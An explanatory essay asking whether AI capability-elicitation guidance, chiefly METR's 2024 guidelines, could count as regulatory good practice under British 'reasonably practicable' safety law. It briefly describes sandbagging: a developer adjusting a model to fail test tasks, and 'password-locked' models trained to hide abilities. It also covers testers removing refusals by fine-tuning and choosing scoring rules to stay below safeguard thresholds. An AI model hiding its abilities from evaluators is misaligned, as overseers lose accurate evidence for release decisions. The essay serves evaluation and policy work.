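# Is Published Guidance on AI Capability Elicitation Mature Enough to Serve as Regulatory Good Practice?

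## What is capability elicitation, and why would a regulator want guidance on it?

Capability elicitation means bringing out what a trained AI model can do. After training, a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has abilities that nobody has listed, and a plain question often fails to reveal them. Testers therefore use prompts, tools, extra computation, agent software or further training to get better performance from the model. Companies and governments rely on test results to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, and testing with too little effort can make a dangerous model look harmless.

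British safety regulators face a similar problem. The law often requires companies to take enough care without specifying how much, so regulators usually point to established good practice. Several bodies have now published guidance on elicitation. The question is whether that guidance is mature enough to serve the same purpose in AI testing.

### One model, three scores

A model's score can depend heavily on the tester. Suppose a company wants to know whether its model can break into computers. A tester sets 20 practice tasks, and in each one the model must find a password hidden on a small test machine.

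The tester starts with a bare prompt containing only a description of the machine and a request for the password. The model cannot interact with the machine, so it has to guess, and it solves 2 tasks. Next the tester adds a scaffold, which is software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work through a task in steps. The model can now run a command, read the result and try something else, and it solves 8 tasks.

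Then the tester gives the model ten attempts at each task. Suppose that, with the scaffold, the model always solves 6 of the tasks, never solves 4, and solves each of the other 10 on one attempt in five. With one attempt per task, it solves 6 + (10 × 0.2) = 8 on average. With ten independent attempts, each of those 10 tasks has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of being solved at least once, so the expected total rises to about 15.

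| What the tester provides | Tokens allowed per task | Tasks solved, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt, one attempt | 2,000 | 2 |
| Scaffold with a command line, one attempt | 200,000 | 8 |
| Same scaffold, ten attempts | 2,000,000 | 15 |

The middle column shows the inference budget, which is the amount of computation a model may spend on a task during a test. It is often counted in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. The model is the same in every row. If the company had promised extra safeguards for any model that solves half the tasks, only the ten-attempt test would require the company to add them.

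Counting the best of ten attempts is fair here because a real attacker, like the tester, could find out whether a password works by trying it. Other tasks have no such check. If the model writes ten plans for making a toxin, someone has to pick out the one that would work, and a user without the expertise to do that gains much less from the nine extra attempts.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes techniques beyond tools and repeated attempts, including prompts that encourage a model to break a task into parts, and set-ups in which several copies of a model criticise or debate one another's answers. The institute calls elicitation part science and part craft, and warns that methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. It also cites research estimating that such techniques improve performance about as much as five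 to twenty times more training computation would, so the invented jump from 2 tasks to 15 should not seem far-fetched.

Under-elicitation is testing that leaves a model's score below what it could reach with effort that others could plausibly apply. How much effort is plausible depends on the user, and the AI Security Institute points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, knowledge of the field they want to misuse, and the computing power they can pay for. A test thorough enough to rule out help for a lone amateur may provide very little evidence about whether the model could help a well-funded criminal group. Testers therefore need to decide which users they are concerned about before deciding how much effort to put into elicitation.

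A success is also stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure. If the model finds the password without the tester giving the answer away, it can do the task, but a failure shows only that this particular attempt did not work. More effort can introduce a different error, because a tester who keeps adjusting the prompts on the same tasks that produce the final score will overstate what the model can do on new ones. Guidance on elicitation has to deal with both underestimates and overestimates, though underestimates are usually more worrying for safety.

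### The duty to do what is reasonably practicable

British health and safety law mostly sets goals and lets whoever creates a risk choose the precautions. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety, calls that person or organisation the duty-holder and holds it legally responsible for managing the risk. In most cases the duty-holder must reduce the risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Risk specialists use "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, to mean the same thing.

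The phrase "reasonably practicable" gets its meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal ruling on a widow's claim against the state body that ran Britain's coal mines. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case note from a social-care charity, the Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to keep the roof and sides of every underground travelling road secure. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to prevent the breach. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out the precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, with the risk insignificant in comparison.

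This is much stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, under which a measure is no longer justified once its cost exceeds its benefit. Under the British duty, the measure stays compulsory unless the duty-holder can show that its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's own staff, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1m to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. HSE gives no formula for the cases in between, only the principle that the larger the risk, the greater the disproportion a duty-holder must accept.

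Now suppose the same duty covered testing effort. The company allowed ten attempts per task, and a regulator asks why it did not allow a hundred. On the invented figures, the model would solve nearly all the one-in-five tasks in a hundred attempts, bringing the total to 16. That is one more task for ten times the computation, which seems a decent reason to stop at ten. But a week's work on a better scaffold might let the model solve some of the 4 tasks it never solved, or none of them, and nobody can tell without doing the work.

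The Edwards scales are awkward to apply to capability testing. A pit prop reduces risk by holding up the roof, but a test reduces risk only if its result changes what the company does next, for instance by leading it to add safeguards or delay a release. The value of extra testing is therefore roughly the chance that it reveals something the earlier testing missed, multiplied by the harm the company would then prevent.

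A hypothetical example shows how little this helps. Suppose the extra work costs £200,000 and the preventable harm is £1bn. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the work is worth doing if it has a better than 1 in 5,000 chance of revealing the danger. If costs had to exceed benefits tenfold to count as grossly disproportionate, the company would have to do the work at anything above 1 in 50,000. The cost is relatively easy to estimate because tokens and staff time have prices, but no tester can distinguish those two probabilities. Estimating them requires some idea of how much more the model could do, which is what the test was meant to measure.

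### Why regulators point to good practice

HSE's inspectors seldom weigh risk against sacrifice themselves, even for conventional hazards. HSE says that in the great majority of cases they compare a company's precautions with relevant good practice, meaning standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. HSE does the weighing when it settles the standard, in discussion with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others. After that, any argument with a company is mostly about whether the standard fits its case and whether the company has applied it properly. A company may use a different method if it can show that the method controls the risk at least as well.

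Formal cost-benefit analysis can still be used for high hazards and for complex or novel situations, including new technology. But HSE is wary of it because it requires converting risk and sacrifice into money, rests on many uncertain assumptions, and produces a result that is only one consideration in the final judgement. Even where no standard fits well, the duty-holder must follow existing good practice as far as it applies and then ask what more it could do.

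Guidance would also let a regulator set a minimum amount of testing, which may be the most important reason to want it for AI. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which explains how the regulator makes decisions, starts from the expectation that precautions will meet relevant good practice whatever the risk estimate in the particular case. Without such a minimum, an AI developer could use circular reasoning to justify light testing. Light testing produces low scores, which support a low risk estimate, which makes further testing look disproportionate. With a fixed minimum, the developer has to do that much testing before it may rely on the result.

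All this assumes that there is a sound standard to point to. For elicitation, the candidates come from five bodies:

- METR is a nonprofit research organisation in California that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, founded in 2023, that tests advanced models and studies how to test them.
- The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023.
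- NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US standards agency, and its AI evaluation guidance comes from a centre that went by the name CAISI until 2026 and now goes by CAISSI.
- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, "the international network" for short, is a group of government institutes that formerly went by the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

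### Does the duty apply to capability tests?

HSE does not regulate the testing of AI models for dangerous capabilities, so any use of its doctrine here is an analogy. HSE says its role covers the use of AI where it affects health and safety in the workplaces it oversees, and in the design, manufacture and supply of machinery and other products for work. Employers must assess the risks from these uses and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE's description of its role does not mention testing what a hacker could do with a general-purpose model. HSE plans new guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI, and says it wants to reach a point where AI risk is "no longer novel".

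The nearest thing to an existing duty is section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work to do whatever testing is necessary to ensure that it is safe and without risks to health. In an answer from before September 2022, a minister confirmed that the section applies to AI and machine learning software (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*).

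That could apply to a developer who sells a model to factories. It is much harder to read it as requiring a test of whether the same model would help a stranger attack a power grid, because the section is about the safety of articles for use at work. Section 6 also wouldn't settle how much effort the testing should involve. The Act prescribes no testing regime, and the minister's answer left it to the supplier to devise sufficient tests.

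Outside workplace law, the UK has little legislation that could support a standard of testing effort. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, found that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator and has depended on developers' voluntary cooperation. The committee identified ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of independent checks on safety claims, of safety evidence before release, and of statutory powers to get access to models. It suggested a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, which would suit a standard of testing effort better than anything in the 1974 Act.

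The UK government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October 2026 that might let ministers order tests of AI models. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as learning how AI cyber incidents occur and preventing repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion piece, says the new clause would reach much further, allowing ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require developers to test their models, and sanction those that did not comply. A developer might count as a critical supplier under the bill if, for example, an energy company used its model.

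Even on that reading, the clause would let ministers demand tests but would not create a standing duty to test so far as is reasonably practicable. Ministers using the power would still have to say what counts as an adequate test. The bill had not become law by late November. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the House of Lords would take it up again on 7 December.

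On 5 December the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, Blaise Metreweli, said developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before release, and compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicines. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected legislation for independent testing the next day. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports his view that dealing with the risks is "not as easy" as passing a law. *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports his worry that British rules could cut the country off from models built by American and Chinese companies. The government prefers to seek an international agreement through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Its plans for that agreement include technical standards and independent verification, so the negotiators would also have to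 decide how much testing is enough.

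## What makes guidance good practice in a regulator's eyes?

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases and the use of good practice* (2003) defines good practice as "standards for controlling risk" that HSE has "judged and recognised" as satisfying the law when a company applies them appropriately to a relevant case. A document that is good practice at one site may therefore not be at another.

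HSE distinguishes good practice from "best practice", which usually means a standard above the legal minimum. AI documents often use "best practice" for any recommended method, so a regulator can infer very little from the label. If a few employers go further than good practice, HSE tells its staff not to enforce the higher standard on others until HSE has evaluated and recognised it. By the same logic, one AI company's decision to spend a month on elicitation would not oblige its competitors to do the same.

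HSE published this guidance for inspectors in 2001 and made minor updates in 2003. It is now reviewing the guidance and describes the 2001 versions as "historical". The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which enforces the same duty at nuclear sites, still relies on most of the guidance's main ideas, and its own guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, dates from October 2025.

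### Which documents carry weight

HSE counts Approved Codes of Practice and its own guidance as recognised sources of good practice. It may also recognise guidance from other government departments, standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and guidance agreed by a trade federation or professional institution that represents a sector. Even unwritten practice can qualify if it is well defined and established across an industry. ONR ranks the sources by the weight they would probably carry in court:

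| Rank | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved Codes of Practice | Special legal status |
| 2 | Guidance published by the regulator | Recognised, without that special status |
| 3 | Guidance from other departments and regulators, standards bodies, industry bodies and professional institutes | Good practice if the regulator recognises it |
| 4 | Unwritten practice that is well established in an industry | Good practice if the regulator recognises it |

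Neither regulator ranks the sources in the third row against one another. A British Standard does not automatically outrank a trade association's guide.

A document's standing also affects how firmly HSE enforces it. Under HSE's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)*, inspectors compare the risk they find at a site with the risk that would remain if the company met the relevant standard, then consider that standard's authority. A "defined" standard comes from legislation or an approved code. An "established" standard is linked to legislation, or is a published or commonly known standard that specialists or industry bodies interpret as meeting a general duty. An "interpretative" standard is one that HSE has not generally published or that an inspector has worked out from first principles. HSE expects tougher action against a company that ignored a well-known standard than against one that had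 little guidance to follow.

Inspectors also need a standard that is specific enough to use. In HSE's example, the law requires only "suitable and sufficient" light, but sector guidance gives a figure in lux. The inspector should use the figure because it best describes what the company has to do, even though the guidance has less authority than the law. An AI regulator enforcing a general duty to test adequately would have the same reason to want guidance with numbers in it.

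### How an approved code works in court

Approved codes get their special status from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Under section 16, HSE may approve a code that gives practical guidance on particular legal requirements. It must first consult the government departments and other bodies it considers appropriate, and obtain the Secretary of State's consent. It then issues a written notice giving the code's start date and the legal provisions it covers.

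Section 17 governs what happens if a company departs from the code. Suppose Parliament created a similar duty for AI developers, and an approved code required ten attempts at each hacking task. A company that allowed only three would not commit an offence by that alone. But if the prosecution proved the departure in a criminal trial, the court would have to treat the relevant point as proved unless the company showed that it had met the legal requirement in another way, perhaps by using a much better scaffold.

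The code would also protect companies. HSE says that following an approved code is enough to comply with the law on the specific matters it covers. A company that made its ten attempts would therefore have a strong defence on that point, even if testers had since learned that fifty attempts revealed much more. The number in the code may go out of date quickly, but correcting it would be slow because HSE can revise or withdraw a code only after another consultation and with the minister's consent.

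HSE couldn't approve a code for frontier AI testing in general, because section 16 covers only certain legislation, mainly sections 2 to 7 of the Act and health and safety regulations. But a new AI law could copy the mechanism. HSE's power to approve all or part of a code that somebody else wrote would be particularly useful, because it would let an AI regulator adopt only the sound chapters of a published elicitation guide.

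### The criteria for recognising a standard

HSE must satisfy itself that a standard is "correctly formulated" before recognising it as good practice. Paragraph 3.9 of the 2003 guidance lists the criteria, which suit factories and chemical plants. Some transfer to AI testing much better than others.

A standard must consider, where relevant, risks to individuals, risks to society and public concern about the hazard. For elicitation, societal risk, meaning the chance of an event that harms many people at once, would matter most. Guidance that required equal effort in testing for petty fraud and for help with a biological weapon would meet this criterion poorly.

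The standard must also reflect the sacrifice and benefits of following it, because companies that do so will not usually weigh them again. A list of elicitation techniques would meet this criterion only if somebody had estimated the resources each technique requires and how much it tends to raise scores.

HSE also considers whether measures are technically feasible and how well they control risk. For elicitation, the corresponding questions are whether a competent team could carry out the method and how much of a model's ability it would bring out.

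The next criteria are hard to apply to elicitation guidance. HSE wants a standard to favour eliminating hazards, avoiding risks and controlling them at source with physical engineering, and to minimise reliance on procedures and protective equipment. ONR gives the example of switching to a hydraulic fluid that does not burn. Elicitation guidance has no equivalent because testing doesn't remove hazards. If anything, these criteria count against relying heavily on tests. An inspector who applied them to AI would first ask whether the developer could have kept the dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

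HSE's requirements for the form of a standard are easier to apply. The standard must clearly define its scope and when it applies. Guidance on elicitation would therefore need to state which models, dangers and users it covers, and whether testers need to retrain the model or only prompt it.

HSE must also be able to specify the practice clearly, either in writing or by pointing to a well-defined industry practice. "Make a serious effort" is too vague, because two testers could follow it and do very different amounts of work. "Ten attempts at each task, with 200,000 tokens per attempt and a command line" is clear enough, but it might not stay adequate for long.

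### When following good practice is not enough

Good practice is a minimum, but HSE applies it more strictly to new plant than to existing plant. New plant must meet current good practice. Existing plant must meet it to the extent needed to satisfy the law, which may mean a partial upgrade where a full one is not reasonably practicable. The AI equivalent of existing plant would be a model already on sale when testers discover better elicitation methods. Retesting a model costs far less than rebuilding a chemical plant, so the developer would have a weaker excuse for not doing it.

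For many hazards, good practice is the minimum and is also sufficient. But HSE warns that it may not be enough where a single event could harm large numbers of people and the circumstances are not fully within the scope of the standard. Where the potential consequences are serious, HSE also gives more weight to sound engineering and operation than to arguments that a failure is unlikely.

Under paragraph 3.8, companies in such cases should first review their accident scenarios and existing precautions, then follow good practice and look for further measures. For the invented hacking test, the company would first consider how an attacker might use the model, then find the relevant guidance and run the ten attempts it prescribed. It would then have to consider whether anything else, such as a week's work on a better scaffold, might reveal more, and do that work unless the cost was grossly disproportionate.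 Developers of the most capable models would often be in this position, because each new model may have abilities that the guidance writers had never tested.

### Four tests for elicitation guidance

HSE's approach suggests four tests for deciding whether a whole body of guidance is mature. HSE publishes no checklist for this, and some of the tests have a firmer basis in its words than others.

| Test | What a regulator would ask | Basis |
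|---|---|---|
| Authority | Has a regulator recognised the guidance, or does it come from a body whose guidance regulators normally recognise? | HSE's definition and list of sources |
| Consensus | Do the people who must follow the guidance, and those who depend on it, broadly agree with it? | HSE's account of how it decides what good practice is |
| Stability | Does the guidance stay valid long enough for a regulator to recognise it and companies to apply it? | Inferred |
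| Effect | Does following the guidance bring out what a model can do? | Inferred from HSE's criterion about the level of risk control |

Consensus would require more than agreement among AI companies. Trade unions take part when HSE settles good practice, and HSE also consults advocacy groups for people concerned by safety issues when it proposes an approved code. An equivalent process for AI would include independent testers and people who could be harmed if a test missed something.

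HSE expects good practice to change, so guidance can be stable without being permanent. New technology may improve control, costs may fall, management practices may change, people may learn more about a hazard, or society may become less willing to accept it. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a now-withdrawn HSE circular for major-hazard inspectors, made the duty-holder responsible for showing that the good practice it relied on was relevant and up to date. Frequently revised guidance can therefore pass this test, provided that regulators and companies can keep up with the revisions. ONR has scheduled the next review of its ALARP guide for January 2029, more than three years after publication. An elicitation guide on that timetable would have to remain useful through several generations of AI models.

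The test of effect is necessary because guidance could pass the other three tests and still be useless. A regulator could recognise a method that everyone agreed on and nobody needed to revise, but that still missed the abilities that matter most.

### Measuring a risk and controlling it

A more basic problem with borrowing HSE's approach is that its definition of good practice covers standards for controlling risk. Elicitation guidance is about measuring risk, which reduces it only if someone acts on the result.

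HSE's enforcement model puts duties to assess risks, submit safety cases and report incidents in a separate category, "compliance and administrative arrangements", because they do not directly control risk. Inspectors judge whether the company's arrangements are absent, inadequate or deficient in minor ways. They do not usually prosecute over a failure that creates no risk in itself, although HSE's *Enforcement decision* guidance confirms that such a failure can still break the law. If a regulator put AI testing in this category, it might treat poor elicitation much like poor paperwork. That would be a mistake where a company relied on the test when deciding to release a dangerous model, and HSE acknowledges that compliance failures and the control of risk are often closely related.

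Inspection standards offer a way around the problem. An examiner who finds a crack in a crane hook has not made the hook stronger, but the owner now knows to stop using it. ONR includes maintenance, inspection and testing schedules, along with methods of risk analysis, in what can count as good practice. A standard for controlling risk can also depend on a method of measurement. After a review, HSE kept the British control limit for asbestos at 0.1 fibres per millilitre of air, measured over four hours. Without a set measurement period, two inspectors could sample the same room and disagree about whether it met the limit.

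Elicitation is harder than either of these. An examiner can check an ultrasonic probe on a piece of steel with a crack of known size, but nobody has a complete list of what a frontier model can do to check an elicitation method against. Unlike the strength of a crane hook, a model's capabilities may also increase as soon as someone releases a better software scaffold for it.

The duty to assess risk is a closer match. The law requires British employers to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks from their work. HSE's *Management of health and safety at work* (2000) combined guidance with an approved code on this duty, so there is precedent for a code that explains how to assess risks as well as how to control them. ONR notes that regulators sometimes apply the idea of good practice to requirements such as "suitable and sufficient", but must be clear which requirement they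 mean. It also warns that a company's written risk assessment is not necessarily suitable and sufficient.

An AI regulator could therefore ask whether a developer's testing was suitable and sufficient for the decision based on it, which fits capability testing better than asking whether the test itself reduced the risk. But if the assessment only has to be proportionate to the risk, as ONR expects, a developer could still use low scores from light testing to justify more light testing. The regulator could instead base the minimum testing effort on the worst harm the model might plausibly enable, regardless of how likely the developer thinks that harm is.

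### How nuclear regulators use good practice

ONR has to apply good practice where an accident could be catastrophic and the technology may be new. It calls this "relevant good practice" and tells inspectors that the concept has no basis in legislation. ONR's view of what counts is likely to persuade a court, but the court makes the final decision. A site operator should not use cost-benefit analysis to reject relevant good practice unless the operator's alternative is demonstrably equivalent or better.

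Relevant good practice can come from outside Britain. For nuclear safety, ONR recognises the safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the reference levels set by a group of western European regulators, along with its own assessment principles. It discourages operators from mixing standards when one applicable standard covers everything. An AI regulator with the same policy would be suspicious of a developer that took the least demanding parts of several elicitation guides. Where industry guidance conflicts with ONR's view, ONR tries to record the difference in its own guidance and bring the two into line.

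Like HSE, ONR treats good practice as only a starting point in novel or high-risk cases. If no relevant good practice exists, it expects the operator to compare its options more rigorously, beginning with the safest. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles drafted with input from nuclear regulators and companies, encourages both to identify likely good practice at the start of a project and agree when "enough evidence is enough". The government has not assessed whether these principles would suit other sectors.

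Agreeing when to stop has been difficult even in the nuclear industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) found that operators often overcomplicate their solutions to avoid challenge from regulators, and that safety cases have become longer and more technical. It attributes steady increases in the cost of nuclear facilities to the erosion of the ALARP principle.

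One of its examples comes from the closed Winfrith reactor, where contractors had spent four years removing asbestos under an approved plan. A change of regulators led to the plan's withdrawal, and the site operator had to obtain an asbestos licence even though its contractor already held one. The extra licence did not change how anyone did the work, but the project lost 12 months and about £8.5m. An AI regulator that kept asking for more tests without saying what would satisfy it could cause similar waste, with developers producing longer reports that add no information about their models.

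## What do METR and the UK AI Security Institute tell testers to do?

METR published its guidelines for capability elicitation in March 2024, along with a set of test tasks, some software and an example protocol for a whole evaluation. The guidelines include a rule for when to stop, which the nuclear industry has found hard to agree on. Nobody can try every trick that a model's users will later think of, so METR wants testers to estimate what the model could do with a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of it first. The tester makes some basic improvements, looks at why the model still fails, and treats each failure according to how easily somebody could fix it.

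METR gives three reasons for testing an improved version of a model. First, a thief, a customer or an employee might retrain the model or give it better tools. Second, even if nobody can obtain the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that define it), a large number of people will try many different prompts. Third, a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test, which is harder to hide from a tester who is trying to raise the score.

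METR based this advice on its experience of which failures seemed easy to fix. When it published the advice, it had not run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the different types of failure behave as it expected. It asked readers to treat the recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### The evaluation around the guidelines

METR's example protocol tests whether an AI system could do serious harm by itself, for instance by breaking into a network and turning its computers into a botnet. METR designed it for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. It does not cover models that give dangerous advice to human experts, although METR thought its elicitation guidelines might help with any capability test.

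Under the protocol, the model's inference budget should be at least twice the cost of the human labour the task would need. If an expert paid £50 an hour would take four hours, the labour would cost £200, so the model should get at least £400 of computation.

METR also has a rule for repeating tests. It applies when a developer's safety argument depends on 95% confidence that a model is below some threshold, but the margin of error after one run of each task still includes the threshold. The tester must then rerun all the tasks until the whole margin lies below the threshold, correcting for the bias from stopping when the results look good. Otherwise the developer must treat the model as above the threshold. The developer has to prove its case, much as the mine owner did in *Edwards*.

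To combine the results, METR sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a human. Level 0 tasks take one to four minutes, and each level takes four times as long as the one before. The tester averages the success rates within each level and adds the averages to get L. The model's "horizon" in hours is 4ᴸ ÷ 60. In one of METR's examples, a model scores 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels and nothing on the last two, so L is 3.34 and the horizon is about 1.7 hours.

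Because L is an exponent, modest gains from elicitation can change the horizon a lot. If a better scaffold raised the success rate by 20 percentage points on two levels, L would rise to 3.74 and the horizon to about 3 hours. METR was willing to defend only one threshold, which it called very conservative. It thought a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer later scaled it up fourfold.

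### Basic elicitation

The tester's first job is to make the model a competent agent. METR's minimum includes some fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and pursues a goal. The model also needs the best available scaffold. The model must at least be able to reason in writing before it acts, run commands and see the results, and keep track of a task too long to fit in its working memory. It should do no worse on these basic skills than earlier models. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the tester should use the best-performing one.

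An outside tester may not be able to meet this minimum, because fine-tuning requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service from the developer. METR also expected AI companies to have much better scaffolds than the basic ones it supplied. A company and an independent laboratory could both follow the guidelines in good faith and get different scores.

The tester makes improvements using a set of development tasks and keeps a separate set of test tasks for the final score. METR suggests using its public tasks for development and its unpublished ones for the test. It also expects testers to create extra tasks for training, to avoid tuning the model too closely to the development set.

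### Three kinds of failure

After the basic work, the tester sorts the remaining failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | One of METR's examples | During development | On the test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the task instructions | Fix or patch all of them | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Make a good-faith effort to fix them | Leave as failures |
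| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix them, or decide to patch them | Leave as failures if already worked on, otherwise patch |

A spurious failure is weak evidence about a model's ability. A bug fix, a small amount of training data or a change to the scaffold would remove it, and the same fix would work on nearly any task. Refusing a task on ethical grounds counts as spurious because a small amount of fine-tuning usually removes refusals. A real failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether more work would help. A trade-off has an easy fix for the task in question, but that fix might cause trouble on others. For example, telling an over-careful model to hurry might make it careless elsewhere.

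METR's categories of failure can be hard to tell apart. Its list of spurious failures includes giving up with plenty of tokens left, while its list of trade-offs includes giving up too easily on a particular approach. A tester reading the record of a failed run could often choose either category. METR gives some signs that a bad habit is spurious: an attentive person without expert knowledge could spot and correct it, GPT-4 could learn to identify it accurately, and it recurs in the same direction, as when a model always assumes that tasks are easier than they are.

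The tester keeps working on the development tasks until every spurious failure has been fixed or patched. The tester may then stop if they have addressed all the major types of failure, or if they have addressed the five largest causes and new types appeared once those were fixed.

This gives a team a definite stopping point, which a regulator would value. But the second stopping condition applies when each round of fixes exposes new problems, and the tester then has little idea how much further the model could improve. METR also does not say how broad a "cause" may be. One tester might count "uses tools badly" as a single cause and go on to four others, while another might split it into five causes and stop there.

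### How 45% can become 75%

Suppose a tester runs a model 100 times. The model succeeds in 45 runs and fails in 20 for spurious reasons, 10 because of trade-offs and 25 because of real limits. The company has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 60% or more.

METR's instructions require the tester to deal with the spurious failures before reporting a score, so the tester cannot report the raw 45%. Counting all 20 spurious failures as successes gives 65%. If the tester has already worked on trade-off failures during development, those 10 runs may still count as failures, and the score stays at 65%. If the tester decided to patch them instead, they can also count as successes, which gives 75%.

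Rerunning gives different scores again. Once a tester removes the cause of a spurious failure, the model may still fail for a real reason. The model succeeded in 45 of the 80 runs that were not spurious failures, or 56%. If the 20 reruns succeed at the same rate, about 11 of them succeed and the final score is about 56%. If the tester also fixes and reruns the trade-off failures, the comparable rate is 45 of 70, and the final score is about 64%.

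| Treatment of the failures | Score | Do METR's guidelines allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them all as failures | 45% | No |
| Fix and rerun the spurious ones | About 56% | Yes, after work on the trade-offs in development |
| Count the spurious ones as successes | 65% | Yes, after work on the trade-offs in development |
| Fix and rerun the spurious ones and the trade-offs | About 64% | Yes |
| Count the spurious ones and the trade-offs as successes | 75% | Yes |

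Rerunning probably gives the better estimate of what the model can do, while counting failures as successes takes less work and is more cautious. But a company that wanted to stay below 60% could choose the second row and still follow every step. A regulator who adopted the guidelines would need to remove that choice, or at least make the company commit to one row before seeing any results.

The guidelines also contain two inconsistencies that lawyers would find quickly. One is that METR's summary tells testers not to correct real failures on the test tasks, but its step-by-step instructions let testers decide during development to patch a particular real failure in both the development and test sets. A very cautious tester could therefore score the model above 75%.

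The other inconsistency concerns outside review. METR suggests that a third party read the test runs and check that each remaining failure belongs to "at least one" of two categories. The first covers failures that are real or trade-offs. The second covers failures that meet one of several conditions, such as never having appeared during development. Under the literal wording, a spurious failure would pass the review if it was new, even though METR has told the tester to fix it. METR presumably meant to require both. If none of the 20 spurious failures had appeared in development, the literal wording would allow the forbidden 45%.

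### Red flags and the final declaration

METR lists several patterns that should make a tester suspicious. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on repeated runs of one task might mean its instructions are ambiguous or the agent sometimes crashes. Success should approach 100% on the easiest tasks and zero on the hardest. If a model fails many easy tasks, the elicitation may be poor, and if it passes some very hard ones, those tasks may be solvable by a lucky guess. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests overfitting, where the tester's improvements work only on the tasks used to develop them.

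Testers can choose which runs to exclude or repeat, but METR says they should not use that discretion to lower the total score. If the score falls significantly after they exclude or repeat runs, METR treats this as a red flag and as evidence that they are gaming the evaluation.

METR is equally wary of testers who explain away good results. They may exclude a task as memorised only if they have specific evidence, such as long passages copied from a known solution, and a surprisingly high score is not enough. If they suspect a success is spurious, METR recommends changing and rerunning the task only if there is a clear bug or a new human attempt shows that the task has become much easier.

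Testers should also run the whole procedure on a reference model such as GPT-4 and check that its score is reasonable. METR gives no figure for "reasonable", but promises one after a full trial run. It also suggests a harder, optional check using a "password-locked" model, trained to hide its abilities unless the prompt contains a password. If the elicitation works, the locked model should score as well as the unlocked one.

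Finally, the testers explain why the model failed in each imperfect test run, account for any red flags, and make two declarations. The first is that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and predictably. METR accepts that another team might still get lucky by trying 100 strategies and finding one that produces large gains within a week.

The second declaration is that any safety margin used is large enough. A safety margin is an allowance added to the measured score for improvements that the developer, or someone who steals the model, might make later. METR (2024) roughly estimated such improvements using agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and warned that its estimates could be too high or too low. The tasks may have suited GPT-4 agents well enough to exaggerate the gains, but a team with access to the weights could probably have achieved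 more.

METR would ideally have another team test both declarations by trying to beat the score, and would compare the projections with what agents later achieve. These checks would give a regulator much better evidence than a signed declaration, but METR does not require them for an evaluation to be valid.

### What METR has done since

METR has not replaced the guidelines. In August 2026 they still had no revision notice, and the figure for the reference model was still missing. The whole set remains at version 0.1, and METR calls the example protocol a "beta" and an early working draft on its *Resources* page. METR had hoped to improve it in numbered versions. Even so, the international network's 2026 guidance refers testers of AI agents to METR's protocol, among other sources.

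METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), a report on a Chinese model with public weights, describes its methods as very similar to those in METR's guide. METR kept 83 tasks for the test and used a separate development suite to improve the scaffold. Its basic scaffold had worked well for most leading models but failed to bring out DeepSeek-V3's abilities, so METR switched to a more elaborate one called Triframe, which improved results significantly. At each step, Triframe has the model write a plan, then three commands based on the plan and three that don't use it. The model scores each command twice, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average.

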